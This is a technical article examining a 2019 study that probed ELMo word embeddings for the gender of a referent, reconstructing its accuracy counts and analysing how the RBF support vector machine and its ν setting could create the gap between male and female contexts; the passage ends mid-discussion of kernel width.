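# Classifier probes for gender in contextual word embeddings and the accuracy gap between male and female contexts

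## Context-dependent word vectors and the gender of a referent

A contextual embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for one occurrence of a word, based on both the word and the rest of the sentence. The numbers for "engineer" may therefore encode the gender of the particular engineer under discussion, which the word itself doesn't specify. Researchers test for this with a probe, a classifier that predicts the gender from the numbers alone. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a probe on embeddings from the language model ELMo. It was correct for 95.1% of male contexts (sentences whose cues mark the person as male) and 80.6% of female ones. They concluded that ELMo carries gender from words like "she" over to other words, and that it does so unequally for men and women, but both conclusions require assumptions beyond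 these two percentages.

### From one vector per word to one per occurrence

A vector is a list of numbers, and the simplest way to make one for a word is to count the words that appear near it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give such counts from Wikipedia in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. The word "pie" appears 442 times near "cherry", and "computer" appears twice. The counts for the same two words are 60 and 0 near "strawberry", and 5 and 1,670 near "digital". Listed in a fixed order, the counts for each word define a point in space. "Cherry" and "strawberry" lie in much the same direction, and "digital" lies in a different one. A full vector of this kind has one number for every word in the vocabulary, and most of them are zero.

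GloVe, a method that Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, introduced, squeezes the counts into a few hundred numbers per word. Each word $i$ gets a vector $w_i$, each neighbouring word $j$ gets a vector $\tilde{w}_j$, and training adjusts all of them until, as nearly as possible,

$$w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j = \log X_{ij},$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ occurs near $i$, and the $b$ terms are corrections for how common each word is. Differences between the resulting vectors can carry meaning. The standard illustration is that "king" minus "queen" comes out close to "man" minus "woman", so gender is already present in vectors of this kind. Stereotypes come along with it. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2016 result on word2vec, a rival method: take the vector for "computer programmer", subtract "man", add "woman", and the closest occupation is "homemaker".

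GloVe vectors are static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence. Zhao and colleagues use the example "the engineer went back to her home". Changing "her" to "his" does not change the GloVe vector for "engineer". Any classifier given only this vector must give the same answer for both sentences, so it gets one right and the other wrong. Its accuracy over a set of such pairs is therefore 50%.

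ELMo and its successors compute a new vector each time a word occurs. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, describe such vectors as representing word instances rather than word types, which are vocabulary entries. The original purpose was to handle ambiguous words. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ELMo, compared the nearest neighbours of "play" in GloVe and ELMo. In GloVe, they were mostly about sport and games. In ELMo, the "play" in a sentence about a baseball fielder was close to another sporting play, and the "play" in a sentence about Broadway was close to another theatrical one.

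A word's vector can change with context even if the word has only one meaning. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much of the variation among a word's vectors a single fixed vector could explain. In every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, the best such vector explained less than 5% of the variation on average, after a correction for the tendency of all vectors in these models to point in similar directions. The words whose vectors varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which are hardly ambiguous. The vector for "engineer" could therefore reflect a "her" in the same sentence, but it also reflects the rest of the sentence, so a probe for gender has to find a pattern that holds across that other variation.

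### How "her" reaches "engineer"

ELMo consists of two recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and update a running state at each step. One runs from left to right and learns to predict the next word; the other runs from right to left and learns to predict the previous one. The vector for a word is the two states joined end to end. ELMo has two layers of this kind above an input layer that ignores context, and users typically combine the layers in a weighted sum. In the example sentence, the left-to-right network has processed only "the engineer" when it produces its half of the vector for "engineer", so that half is the same whether the sentence goes on to "her" or "his". Any information from "her" must come through the right-to-left network, which processes "home" and "her" first and then has to retain that information through "to", "back" and "went".

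Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented BERT the same year (*BERT*, 2018). It replaces the word-by-word procedure with self-attention. Each layer recomputes every word's vector as a weighted sum over all the words in the sentence, with weights that depend on the vectors. The survey *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) stresses that a position can draw on any other position directly, whereas a recurrent network may need several steps. The vector for "engineer" can therefore take in information from "her" in a single layer, and the smaller version of BERT has twelve layers. The training procedure selects 15% of the words, hides most of them, and has the model predict all the selected words from the context on both sides. This plausibly favours carrying gender information from one word to another, because such information helps the model predict a hidden "her".

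Many language models, GPT-2 among them, let each word attend only to the words before it. In such a model, the vector for "engineer" in "the engineer went back to her home" cannot depend on the pronoun. A gender cue can affect the noun's vector only if it comes before the noun, as in "after she finished, the engineer went home". Whether a probe can succeed therefore depends partly on word order, apart from any bias in the model.

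### Four senses of gender

In *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) say that two expressions corefer when they refer to the same entity, as "the engineer" and "her" do on the natural reading of the example. Coreference resolution is the task of finding which expressions in a text corefer.

Zhao and colleagues label an occupation word as female if a female word corefers with it. This is the word's referent gender, the gender of the person it refers to in a given sentence. "Her" can affect the vector for "engineer" even if the model has not resolved the coreference. Ethayarajh found that the vectors of words in the same sentence become more similar in ELMo's upper layers, so some of the influence may come just from the words being in the same sentence.

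Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, separate referent gender (they write "referential") from three other things that are often also called gender. Lexical gender belongs to a word rather than a person, so "mother" is female even in "every mother worries", which refers to no particular mother. Grammatical gender is a noun class that governs agreement, so Spanish *persona* is feminine even when the person is a man. Many English speakers who hear "my cousin is a librarian" infer that the cousin is a woman. Cao and Daumé classify this inference under social gender, a broader term for the roles and traits that a society attaches to men and women. The corresponding notion for a language model is stereotypical gender, the gender the model associates with a word regardless of the sentence it appears in.

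Linguists disagree about whether English has grammatical gender. Cao and Daumé follow the common view that it has none, while Jurafsky and Martin count the contrast between "he", "she" and "it" as grammatical. The dispute hardly matters for "engineer" or "nurse", which have neither lexical gender nor gendered forms. Occupation words like these are useful for these experiments because only referent gender and stereotypical gender remain, and the two can disagree. In "the engineer went back to her home", the referent is a woman, but the stereotypical engineer is a man. A probe that ignored the pronouns and predicted "male" for every engineer and "female" for every nurse would still do well on any collection of text in which the stereotypes mostly held.

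The experiments allow only two labels, male and female, which leaves out people who go by singular "they" or by newer pronouns such as "ze" and "xey", and people whose pronouns change with time or setting. Cao and Daumé examined a sample of about 150 language-processing papers that mention gender. Of the 84 they could classify on this question, 92.8% assumed that social gender is binary. They also ran five coreference systems of the time on texts by and about trans people. Every system found at least 95% of the uses of "he" and "she" that refer to someone, but on average the systems found only around 13% of the newer pronouns. Results for "he" and "she" may therefore not apply to other pronouns.

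A probe trained with a two-way label cannot indicate that a vector holds no gender information. For the vector of "engineer" in "the engineer went home", it will still output "male" or "female". The label also describes a pronoun or noun in the text, and describes a person only through that word. Cao and Daumé mention men who perform in drag and go by "she" on stage and "he" off it. A "female context" is only a sentence with "she", "her", "mother" or a similar word in the right place.

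### What a probe measures

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the method formally. A model $f$ maps an input $x$ to a vector $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$. The probe $g$ is a second classifier that takes this vector and outputs a prediction $\hat{z}$ of some property, in this case referent gender. The researcher trains only $g$ and keeps the weights of $f$ frozen. The researcher labels a collection of sentences, runs them through the model, and splits the resulting vectors into training data and test data, using the test data only to score the probe. Without this split, a flexible probe could get a perfect score by memorising its examples.

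A probe's accuracy means little without a chance level, the accuracy a classifier could reach without using the vectors. With equal numbers of male and female contexts, the chance level is 50%. If three quarters of the contexts are male, always answering "male" is 75% accurate.

Overall accuracy can also hide a difference between the two groups. Suppose a probe gives these answers on 200 test sentences (the numbers are invented):

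| True referent gender | Probe answers "male" | Probe answers "female" | Total | Per-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| Female | 30 | 70 | 100 | 70% |

The probe labels 160 of the 200 contexts correctly, an overall accuracy of 80%. Per-class accuracy, also called recall, is the share of one true class that the probe labels correctly, and here the accuracy gap is 20 percentage points in favour of male contexts. If we test the same probe on 180 male contexts and 20 female ones, and its per-class accuracies stay the same, it labels 162 and 14 correctly. Overall accuracy rises to 88% even though the probe has not improved, and it now does worse than always answering "male", which would be correct 90% of the time.

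High accuracy on one class does not by itself show that a probe uses its input. A probe that ignored its input and answered "male" at random 90% of the time would, on average, score 90% on male contexts and 10% on female ones. For any probe that ignores its input, the two accuracies have an expected sum of 100%, however often it answers "male". The accuracies in the table add up to 160%, so this probe does use some information from its input.

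Zhao and colleagues' probe did much better than 50% on both male and female contexts. They drew their first inference from this result, which they described as "demonstrating that ELMo does propagate gender information to other words". Propagation is the transfer of gender information from a cue such as "her" into the vector of another word. Inferring it from accuracy requires assuming that the probe found the information in the vector and did not supply it from its own training, and that the information came from the cue and not from the occupation. Belinkov observes that researchers have read high probing accuracy as a sign of a representation's "quality" or "readability", often without defining either term, and that the score depends on the probe and its data as well as on the model.

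Their second inference, from unequal accuracy to unequal propagation, assumes that the probe makes its mistakes where the vectors hold less information, which may not be true. The invented probe labelled 120 sentences male when only 100 were. A probe that favours one label can produce an accuracy gap like this even when the vectors mark men and women equally clearly.

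## The 2019 experiment on ELMo

Zhao and colleagues published their experiment in June 2019 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The paper is six pages long, including references, and describes the probe in two paragraphs. Two other analyses come first. One counts male and female pronouns in ELMo's training text, which suggests why a model might handle the two genders differently. The other looks for directions in ELMo's vector space that correspond to gender, which gives some idea of what a probe could be detecting.

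### Pronouns in the training text

Peters and colleagues trained ELMo on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of about 30 million English sentences. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) report in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* that they removed duplicate sentences, which shrank the text from about 2.9 billion words to 0.8 billion, and put the sentences in random order. Ngo (2021) notes in *No News is Good News* that the examples are single sentences from news articles. ELMo therefore had no chance to learn how a pronoun relates to a noun in the previous sentence.

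Zhao and colleagues counted "he", "his" and "him" as male pronouns and "she" and "her" as female ones. They also counted how often each kind occurs together with an occupation word. The male shares in the last column follow from their counts:

| | Male pronouns | Female pronouns | Male share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occurrences | 5,300,000 | 1,600,000 | 76.8% |
| With stereotypically male occupations | 170,000 | 33,000 | 83.7% |
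| With stereotypically female occupations | 81,000 | 36,000 | 69.2% |

The counts are rounded, so the shares could be off by about a percentage point. There are 3.3 male pronouns for every female one. The ratio rises to 5.2 near stereotypically male occupations and falls to 2.3 near stereotypically female ones, so male pronouns outnumber female ones in both groups. Always guessing a male pronoun is therefore the most accurate strategy for someone who knows only which group the occupation belongs to.

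Most of this skew comes from the smaller number of female pronouns overall. If each co-occurrence involves a different pronoun, similar shares of male and female pronouns (4.7% and 4.3%) occur with a listed occupation.

The two groups of occupations come from *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by an overlapping team. It lists 40 occupations with the percentage of women in each, according to US labour statistics for 2017. Women are a minority in 20 of them and a majority in the other 20. The "stereotypically female" occupations therefore range from editors (52% women) to secretaries (95%), and the label describes employment rather than what people or ELMo associate with the word. The average share of women across the 20 female-majority occupations is 76%, yet 69% of the pronouns near them are male. The comparison is rough because the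 average weights every occupation equally, while news articles mention some more than others. A nearby pronoun may also refer to someone else. For example, "the nurse told him to wait" adds a male pronoun to the count for nurses.

Zhao and colleagues say this skew leads to gender bias in ELMo's vectors. That is plausible, because ELMo's training text had over three times as many male pronouns as female ones. But they did not train a second ELMo on balanced text for comparison, so the skew is only a possible cause of the probe's accuracy gap.

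### Two directions of gender

The second analysis adapts a method for static vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences would be parallel if gender were a single direction in the space, but they aren't, partly because many of the words have other uses ("man the station"). The researchers therefore looked for the direction that the differences have most in common.

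They did so with principal component analysis. Given difference vectors $d_1, \dots, d_n$, the first component is the direction along which they are longest overall:

$$u_1 = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u \cdot d_i)^2.$$

Each later component is the best direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. A component "explains" a share of the variance, which is its sum of squares divided by the total for all components. For example, if the only differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), their squares add up to 18 along the horizontal axis and 2 along the vertical one, so the first component is horizontal and explains 90% of the variance. In the word2vec vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, one component explained most of the variance, whereas the shares for random vectors fell off gradually.

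Zhao and colleagues applied the method to occupation words in context. They sampled 400 sentences with at least one gendered word from OntoNotes, a corpus annotated for coreference. They made a gender-swapped copy of each sentence, changing "he" to "she" and vice versa, and subtracted one ELMo vector for the occupation word from the other. In an example from the slides of a later talk, Zhao (2020), *Detecting and Mitigating Bias in NLP*, a driver stops at a hospital "because she was paid to do so", and the copy has "he" instead. The sentences are otherwise identical, so any difference between the two vectors for "driver" comes from the pronoun.

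Zhao and colleagues found two components that stood out. To interpret them, they took a few sentence pairs from WinoBias, a test set from the 2018 paper with sentences such as "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake", and plotted the vectors of the occupation words that the pronouns refer to. One component separated words in male contexts from words in female contexts, and the other separated "lawyer" and "developer" from "cashier" and "nurse". They call these components contextual gender and occupational gender, which correspond to referent gender and stereotypical gender.

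The occupational component is surprising given how they computed it. Suppose the vector for occupation $o$ in a context of gender $g$ were simply a sum, $v_{o,g} = a_o + b_g$, with one part from the occupation and one from the pronoun. Subtracting the male version from the female one would give

$$v_{o,f} - v_{o,m} = b_f - b_m,$$

which is the same for every occupation. Any stereotype in $a_o$ would cancel out. An occupational component can therefore come out of the differences only if the pronoun interacts with the occupation, for instance if changing "he" to "she" moves "nurse" in a somewhat different direction from "lawyer". The pattern could also be an accident of the plot, which shows whole vectors for a few hand-picked words, whereas the components come from differences. Zhao and colleagues themselves write only that the components "seem to represent" the two kinds of gender. The contextual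 component is on firmer ground, since a consistent effect of the pronoun is exactly what this subtraction isolates.

Zhao and colleagues also do not say whether they subtracted the mean of the vectors first, as standard principal component analysis does. In the example with (3, 1) and (3, −1), the mean is (3, 0), and subtracting it removes the shift that both differences share. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoid this by centring each pair of words on its own midpoint. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026), which applies the technique to static embeddings, assumes that the differences already average to zero. Since one of Zhao and colleagues' components separates male from female contexts, their method probably preserved the shared effect of the pronoun.

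Zhao and colleagues contrast ELMo's two components with GloVe, "which only has one", and cite Bolukbasi and colleagues for this. The two analyses are not directly comparable, because Bolukbasi and colleagues ran theirs on word2vec and used GloVe to check that occupations lean towards "she" or "he" in a similar order there. They also subtracted different words from each other, while Zhao and colleagues subtracted two occurrences of the same word, which would always give zero in GloVe.

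Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, used a method closer to the original analysis on ELMo. They swapped words such as "he" and "she" in randomly sampled sentences and subtracted the vectors of the gendered words themselves. One component dominated, as in word2vec, though by a smaller margin. The number of components thus seems to depend on which vectors are subtracted, so finding two components rather than one is little evidence of a difference between ELMo and GloVe.

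Newer models show a similar pattern for gendered words. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, used nine word pairs and found that the first component explained between 32% and 42% of the variance in four language models. For one of them, Mistral-7B, they thought the top two components together captured gender better. They also tested how well the components predicted gender. With Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier told female from male first names with 75.5% accuracy from the whole vector, 75.2% from its position along the first component alone, and 50.8%, about chance, from the second. The same test on ELMo's occupational component would have shown whether it carries information about gender or only appears to in a plot.

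### How the occupation words got their labels

For the probe, Zhao and colleagues again used OntoNotes, collecting sentences that contain both an occupation word and a gendered word such as "he" or "mother". They took the label from a gendered word that corefers with the occupation word, as "her" does in "the engineer went back to her home". They presumably dropped sentences with no such word, since the procedure gives them no label.

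This produced 601 labelled occupation words, which they split into 539 for training and 62 for testing. They then added a copy of each sentence with all the gendered words swapped. For the example above, the copy is "The engineer went back to his home", labelled "male". If every sentence yields one copy, the training data contain 539 male and 539 female contexts, and the test data contain 62 of each. Because they split the data before swapping, both versions of a sentence are always in the same set, and the probe does not train on a near-copy of a test sentence. The swapping also limits a probe that uses only the occupation to 50% accuracy, as with GloVe vectors.

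The original sentences were probably about men far more often than women. In their earlier paper, Zhao and colleagues found that over 80% of the OntoNotes entities with a gendered pronoun among their mentions were male. Mentions of men were also more than twice as likely as mentions of women to contain a job title. If both figures carry over to the probe's data, men outnumbered women by at least eight to one before the swapping. Around 55 of the 62 original test sentences would then be about men, and most of the female contexts in the test would be artificial copies. This matters if swapping leaves traces in a sentence.

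It is less clear which occupation words Zhao and colleagues used. They refer to the list in the 2018 paper, but that paper mentions two: the 40 occupations with labour statistics, and more than 900 job titles from a gazetteer. The longer list seems more likely, because the description of the probe gives "doctor" and "engineer" as examples, and neither is among the 40. That list could include words like "chairman", whose form indicates gender, and a probe could label such a word correctly without using the context.

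### The scores and the counts behind them

Zhao and colleagues then trained a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, to predict the label from the ELMo vector of the occupation word. It was correct for 95.1% of the male contexts and 80.6% of the female ones.

They don't give the number of correct answers, but it is possible to work it out. With 62 contexts of each gender, 50 correct answers make 80.65%, and 59 make 95.16%. These match the published figures if Zhao and colleagues cut off the remaining decimals (with ordinary rounding, 59 out of 62 would be 95.2%). No other whole number comes close: 58 correct answers would make 93.5%, and 60 would make 96.8%. The fit also suggests that 62 is the number of test contexts per gender. If it were the total for both, there would be 31 of each, and no whole number out of 31 gives 95.1%. The following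 table is therefore a reconstruction and does not appear in the paper:

| True referent gender | Probe answers "male" | Probe answers "female" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 59 | 3 | 62 |
| Female | 12 | 50 | 62 |

On these numbers, the probe labelled 109 of 124 contexts correctly (87.9%). The accuracy gap of 14.5 percentage points amounts to nine contexts. The probe mislabelled four times as many female contexts as male ones. It labelled 71 contexts as male and 53 as female, although the two were equally common.

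The probe made 15 mistakes across the 62 sentence pairs, three of them on male contexts. It got both versions right in 47 pairs if each mistake fell in a different pair, and in 50 if the three male mistakes fell in pairs where the female version was also wrong. So in at least three quarters of the pairs, the probe changed its answer correctly when only the gendered words changed. For an occupation word with the same form in both versions, this can happen only if the vector depends on the gendered words around it.

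Zhao and colleagues describe the gap in several ways. In the introduction, they write that one can predict male entities from occupation words "14% more accurately" than female ones. This describes the measurement, although the gap is 14 percentage points, and the score for male contexts is 18% higher than the score for female contexts. In the discussion of the probe, they write that male information is "more accurately represented in ELMo" and that ELMo "propagates the information unequally". Zhao's 2020 slides similarly describe male information as "14% more accurately propagated than female". The statements in the discussion and slides are about what the vectors contain and how ELMo transfers information between words, but the experiment measured only how accurately a classifier could predict gender.

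### Details the paper leaves out

Zhao and colleagues do not report whether they used ELMo's top layer alone or a weighted sum of all three layers. Peters and colleagues describe both options. The sum would mix information about the context with information from the bottom layer, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The gap between the 95.1% and 80.6% accuracies might be different with another version of the vectors.

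They also omit the width of the RBF kernel, which controls how far the influence of each training example extends. They report tuning one other classifier setting over ten values from 0.1 to 1, but do not say which data they used to choose the value. They could have held back part of the 539 training sentences. If they instead chose the value that scored best on the 62 evaluation sentences, the published scores would be somewhat too high.

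The paper doesn't mention repeated runs. A different random split into 539 and 62 would put other sentences in the test set, and the scores would change. Two of the other studies suggest by how much. Basta and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on ELMo vectors to predict whether a word is stereotypically male or female. Over ten runs with random samples, accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 88.4%, even though each run had 4,000 test words. An and colleagues split their 470 first names at random five times. For logistic regression classifiers trained on the whole vectors, the standard deviation of the accuracy was between 1.1 and 4.9 percentage points, depending on the language model. With 62 test contexts per gender, one more misclassified sentence lowers the accuracy for that gender by 1.6 points.

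The paper also has no baselines for the probe. A linear classifier on the same vectors would have shown whether the curved boundary made any difference. A classifier on static vectors such as GloVe would have been less informative, because its overall accuracy would be 50% wherever the occupation word is the same in male and female contexts. It could still have favoured "male", though, because the split of its correct answers between the two contexts can't be predicted.

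Zhao and colleagues also do not break the results down by occupation. If all 12 mistakes on female contexts involved stereotypically male occupations, that would suggest that the occupation interferes with the pronoun, while an even spread across occupations would suggest that female pronouns have a weaker effect in general. Nor do they mention whether they replaced people's names before swapping. They did so in the 2018 paper, turning "John went to his house" into "E1 went to her house". Without that step, a swapped sentence could combine "John" with "her".

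Zhao and colleagues describe a split into "training and test" but report the accuracies "on development data". Researchers normally use development data to choose settings and leave test data untouched until the end. The reconstructed counts indicate that "test" and "development" refer to the same 62 sentences and their swapped copies. If Zhao and colleagues also used those sentences to tune the classifier, they had no unseen data left to check the gap on.

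## The nonlinear classifier and its settings

Zhao and colleagues trained a support vector machine, which labels a new vector according to which side of a boundary it falls on. The settings determine which patterns the classifier can find. They also affect the offset, a constant in the classifier's score. Changing the offset can reduce mistakes for one gender while increasing them for the other.

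### From the margin to a sum of similarities

Each training vector $x_i$ has a label $y_i$, which is +1 for a female context and −1 for a male one. A linear classifier computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ for a vector $x$ and labels it female if the score is positive. The weights $w$ set the direction of the boundary between the two classes, and the offset $b$ sets its position. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|$.

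If one flat boundary separates the two groups, many others do too. A support vector machine picks the one with the widest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training vector. A new vector that differs slightly from a training vector will then usually fall on the same side as that training vector. According to *Support Vector Machines*, a chapter in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, a wider margin generally means fewer errors on new data. When the groups overlap, training allows some vectors inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary but penalizes each one.

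Only the vectors on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side affect the result. These are the support vectors. The best $w$ is a weighted sum of them, so the score becomes

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x) + b,$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are zero for all other training vectors. The training vectors now enter only through dot products, which measure similarity. Another measure of similarity, called a kernel, can take their place. The RBF kernel is

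$$k(x, x') = \exp(-\gamma \|x - x'\|^2).$$

The kernel equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster if $\gamma$ is large. The score is a weighted sum plus an offset $b$. Female support vectors add to the sum, male ones subtract from it, and nearby ones count for more. The offset is a parameter of the classifier, not of ELMo, and is the same for every vector. Raising it can change "male" answers to "female" but never the reverse, so it never lowers accuracy on female contexts or raises accuracy on male ones.

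### A pattern that a linear probe misses

Imagine a model whose vectors have two coordinates. The first is +1 if the occupation is stereotypically female and −1 if it is stereotypically male. The second is +1 if the pronoun matches the stereotype and −1 if it doesn't. Referent gender is then the product of the two:

| Context | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, "she" | +1 | +1 | +1 (female) |
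| nurse, "he" | +1 | −1 | −1 (male) |
| engineer, "he" | −1 | +1 | −1 (male) |
| engineer, "she" | −1 | −1 | +1 (female) |

Neither coordinate predicts gender alone. A linear support vector machine trained on these four points learns $w = 0$, because any direction that helps classify one point hurts equally on the opposite point. It assigns all four points the same gender and scores 50%. A hand-picked line can label three points correctly by separating one point from the others. If only the nurse with "she" is on the female side, accuracy is 100% on men and 50% on women. If only the engineer with "he" is on the male side, the gap reverses. The form of the probe can therefore produce a large accuracy gap even in perfectly symmetric data.

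An RBF probe labels all four points correctly. The squared distance is 4 between neighbouring corners and 8 between opposite ones, so with $\gamma = 1/4$ the similarities are 0.37 and 0.14. With equal weights of 1 and no offset, the score for the nurse with "she" is

$$1 + 0.14 - 0.37 - 0.37 = 0.40.$$

By symmetry, the other female point also scores 0.40, and the two male points score −0.40. The score of any point, including a new one, is the product of two terms, one with the sign of the first coordinate and one with the sign of the second, so the boundary runs exactly along the two axes.

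Chang and Lin (2001) note in *Training ν-Support Vector Classifiers* that an RBF kernel makes any set of distinct training points separable, so the perfect score on the four training points would not be evidence by itself.

If a linear probe succeeds on new data, a single direction in the vector space predicts gender. A later layer of the model could extract this information with one weighted sum, although it may not. Success with an RBF probe shows that some smooth function of the vector predicts gender. In the four-point example, the probe itself combines the stereotype and the match into a gender. Researchers need both probes to tell the two cases apart, and Zhao and colleagues reported only the RBF one. In their plot of ELMo vectors, one component separated male from female contexts, so a linear probe might well have succeeded too.

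Evidence from newer models points the same way, with some complications. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews the idea that neural networks represent properties as directions. Researchers have found that gender is linear in the language model LLaMA 2, but that days of the week lie on a circle in other models. The gender finding concerns pairs such as "king" and "queen" in the model's last layer, so it may not hold for the referent gender of "engineer" in a middle layer.

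The survey also describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. Colour is a product here, as gender is in the table, because a stone is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is Black, or if neither is true. A linear probe can therefore score low because the researchers chose different categories from those the model uses.

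### Gender left over after debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, had already used an RBF classifier to look for gender that a simpler measure missed. They studied two methods for debiasing static word vectors. One, by Bolukbasi and colleagues, subtracts each supposedly neutral word's component along the gender direction. "Nurse" then leans towards neither "he" nor "she", but it can still be close to words with similar stereotypes, such as "receptionist". Gonen and Goldberg argued that debiasing mostly hides the bias, because the distances between words still reflect it.

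Their test used 5,000 words that leaned strongly towards "he" or "she" in the original vectors, half in each direction. They trained the classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on the other 4,000. It classified 98.25% of them correctly before debiasing and 88.88% afterwards. Basta and colleagues, who repeated the test on ELMo, quote these two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake. Their own average accuracy was 85.56%. The labels in both studies describe stereotypical gender, so neither study measured whether a pronoun affects the vector of an occupation word.

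Gonen and Goldberg's result does not require a nonlinear pattern. Subtracting one direction leaves hundreds of others, and a linear classifier might find gender in those. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed directions repeatedly to deal with this. They train a linear classifier with weights $w$, replace every vector $x$ by

$$x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

and train a new classifier on the results. They repeat this until linear classifiers do no better than chance. On GloVe vectors, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49%, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. The four-point example is an extreme case of this problem, since a linear classifier is at chance from the beginning and there is nothing for the method to remove.

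In *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) extended the removal of gender information to nonlinear patterns. They could prevent a classifier with a particular kernel from predicting gender, but other nonlinear classifiers could still predict it. Even a nonlinear probe's failure to predict gender is therefore weak evidence that a vector contains no gender information.

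### The setting ν and the offset

A support vector machine needs a setting that controls how many training vectors may violate the margin. Zhao and colleagues used a version called ν-SVC, after the Greek letter nu, and tried ν = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For $l$ training examples, Chang and Lin state the problem as

$$\min_{w,\, b,\, \rho,\, \xi} \; \frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 - \nu\rho + \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \xi_i$$

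subject to

$$y_i\,(w \cdot \phi(x_i) + b) \geq \rho - \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \geq 0, \qquad \rho \geq 0.$$

Here $\phi$ maps a vector into a space where the kernel is a dot product. The edges of the margin lie at scores of $+\rho$ and $-\rho$, and $\xi_i$ is the amount by which example $i$ falls short of its edge. An example with a positive $\xi_i$ is a margin error, meaning it is inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary.

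In the solution, each weight $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and $1/l$, and the weights add up to ν. Every margin error has the maximum weight, $1/l$, so there can be at most $\nu l$ of them. Since no weight exceeds $1/l$, it takes at least $\nu l$ support vectors to reach a total of ν. So ν is an upper bound on the fraction of margin errors and a lower bound on the fraction of support vectors. With 539 sentences and their swapped copies, $l$ is 1,078, so at ν = 0.1 there are at most 107 margin errors and at least 108 support vectors.

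The female and male weights must also have equal totals, so when there are equal numbers of male and female contexts, the two bounds hold for each gender separately. At ν = 0.1, the classifier mislabels at most 10% of the training contexts of either gender, so the accuracy gap on the training data is at most 10 percentage points. An accuracy gap of 14.5 points on new sentences would then have to come partly from how well the classifier generalizes. At ν = 0.6, the bound is too loose to be very informative.

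Equal totals also limit ν to at most twice the smaller class's share of the data, so ν = 1 is possible only when the classes are exactly balanced. If men outnumbered women by eight to one before the gender swapping, the original data would have allowed only two of the ten values, 0.1 and 0.2.

At ν = 1, all 1,078 weights must equal $1/l$ to reach the required total. The score becomes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\,\text{mean}_{\text{female}}\; k(x_i, x) - \text{mean}_{\text{male}}\; k(x_i, x)\,\right] + b.$$

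Each mean is, up to a constant, a smoothed density of that gender's training vectors, so it is high where they are close together. Without the offset, the classifier would predict the gender whose density is higher at $x$.

But the training problem does not determine the offset here. Raising $b$ slightly reduces $\xi_i$ for each of the 539 female examples and increases it by the same amount for each of the 539 male ones. The total stays the same, so every value of $b$ is equally good as long as $\rho$ is large enough. Chang and Lin give a smaller example with four equally weighted points, in which $b$ can lie anywhere in an interval.

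Software must still assign a value to $b$. Zhao and colleagues cite Chang and Lin's program LIBSVM for this classifier. Its rule uses the examples whose weights are strictly between 0 and $1/l$, which lie exactly on the edges of the margin. If a class has no such examples, the program takes the midpoint of the range allowed for that class's edge. At ν = 1 this range has no upper end. In a copy of the code from February 2019, hosted by the DragonFly BSD project, the upper end keeps its initial value of infinity. The midpoint is then infinite for both classes, and $b$ depends on the difference between two infinities, which is undefined. Comparing an undefined score with zero gives false, so the program should give every vector the same label and be right for all contexts of one gender and none of the other. If the researchers used this code, they therefore cannot have obtained the published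 scores with ν = 1.

For smaller values of ν, the offset is usually well defined, but it still depends on ν. Suppose ν = 0.6 and few examples lie exactly on the edges of the margin. Then about 60% of each gender's training examples fall short of their edge. Suppose also that, before adding the offset, these edges are at scores of 0.10 for women and −0.20 for men. The threshold is halfway between them, at −0.05, so $b = 0.05$. A different ν would move the two edges, generally by different amounts, and the threshold would move with them. This procedure does not ensure that the probe is equally accurate for both genders.

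### The width of the kernel

Zhao and colleagues do not report $\gamma$, so they may have used their software's default. Chang and Lin give this default on the program's home page, *LIBSVM*, as 1 divided by the number of coordinates. A single layer of ELMo produces 1,024 numbers per word, which would make $\gamma$ about 0.001. The exponent is then minus the average squared difference between the two vectors' corresponding coordinates. If the coordinates of the two vectors vary independently around the same means with variance $v$, this average is about $2v$.

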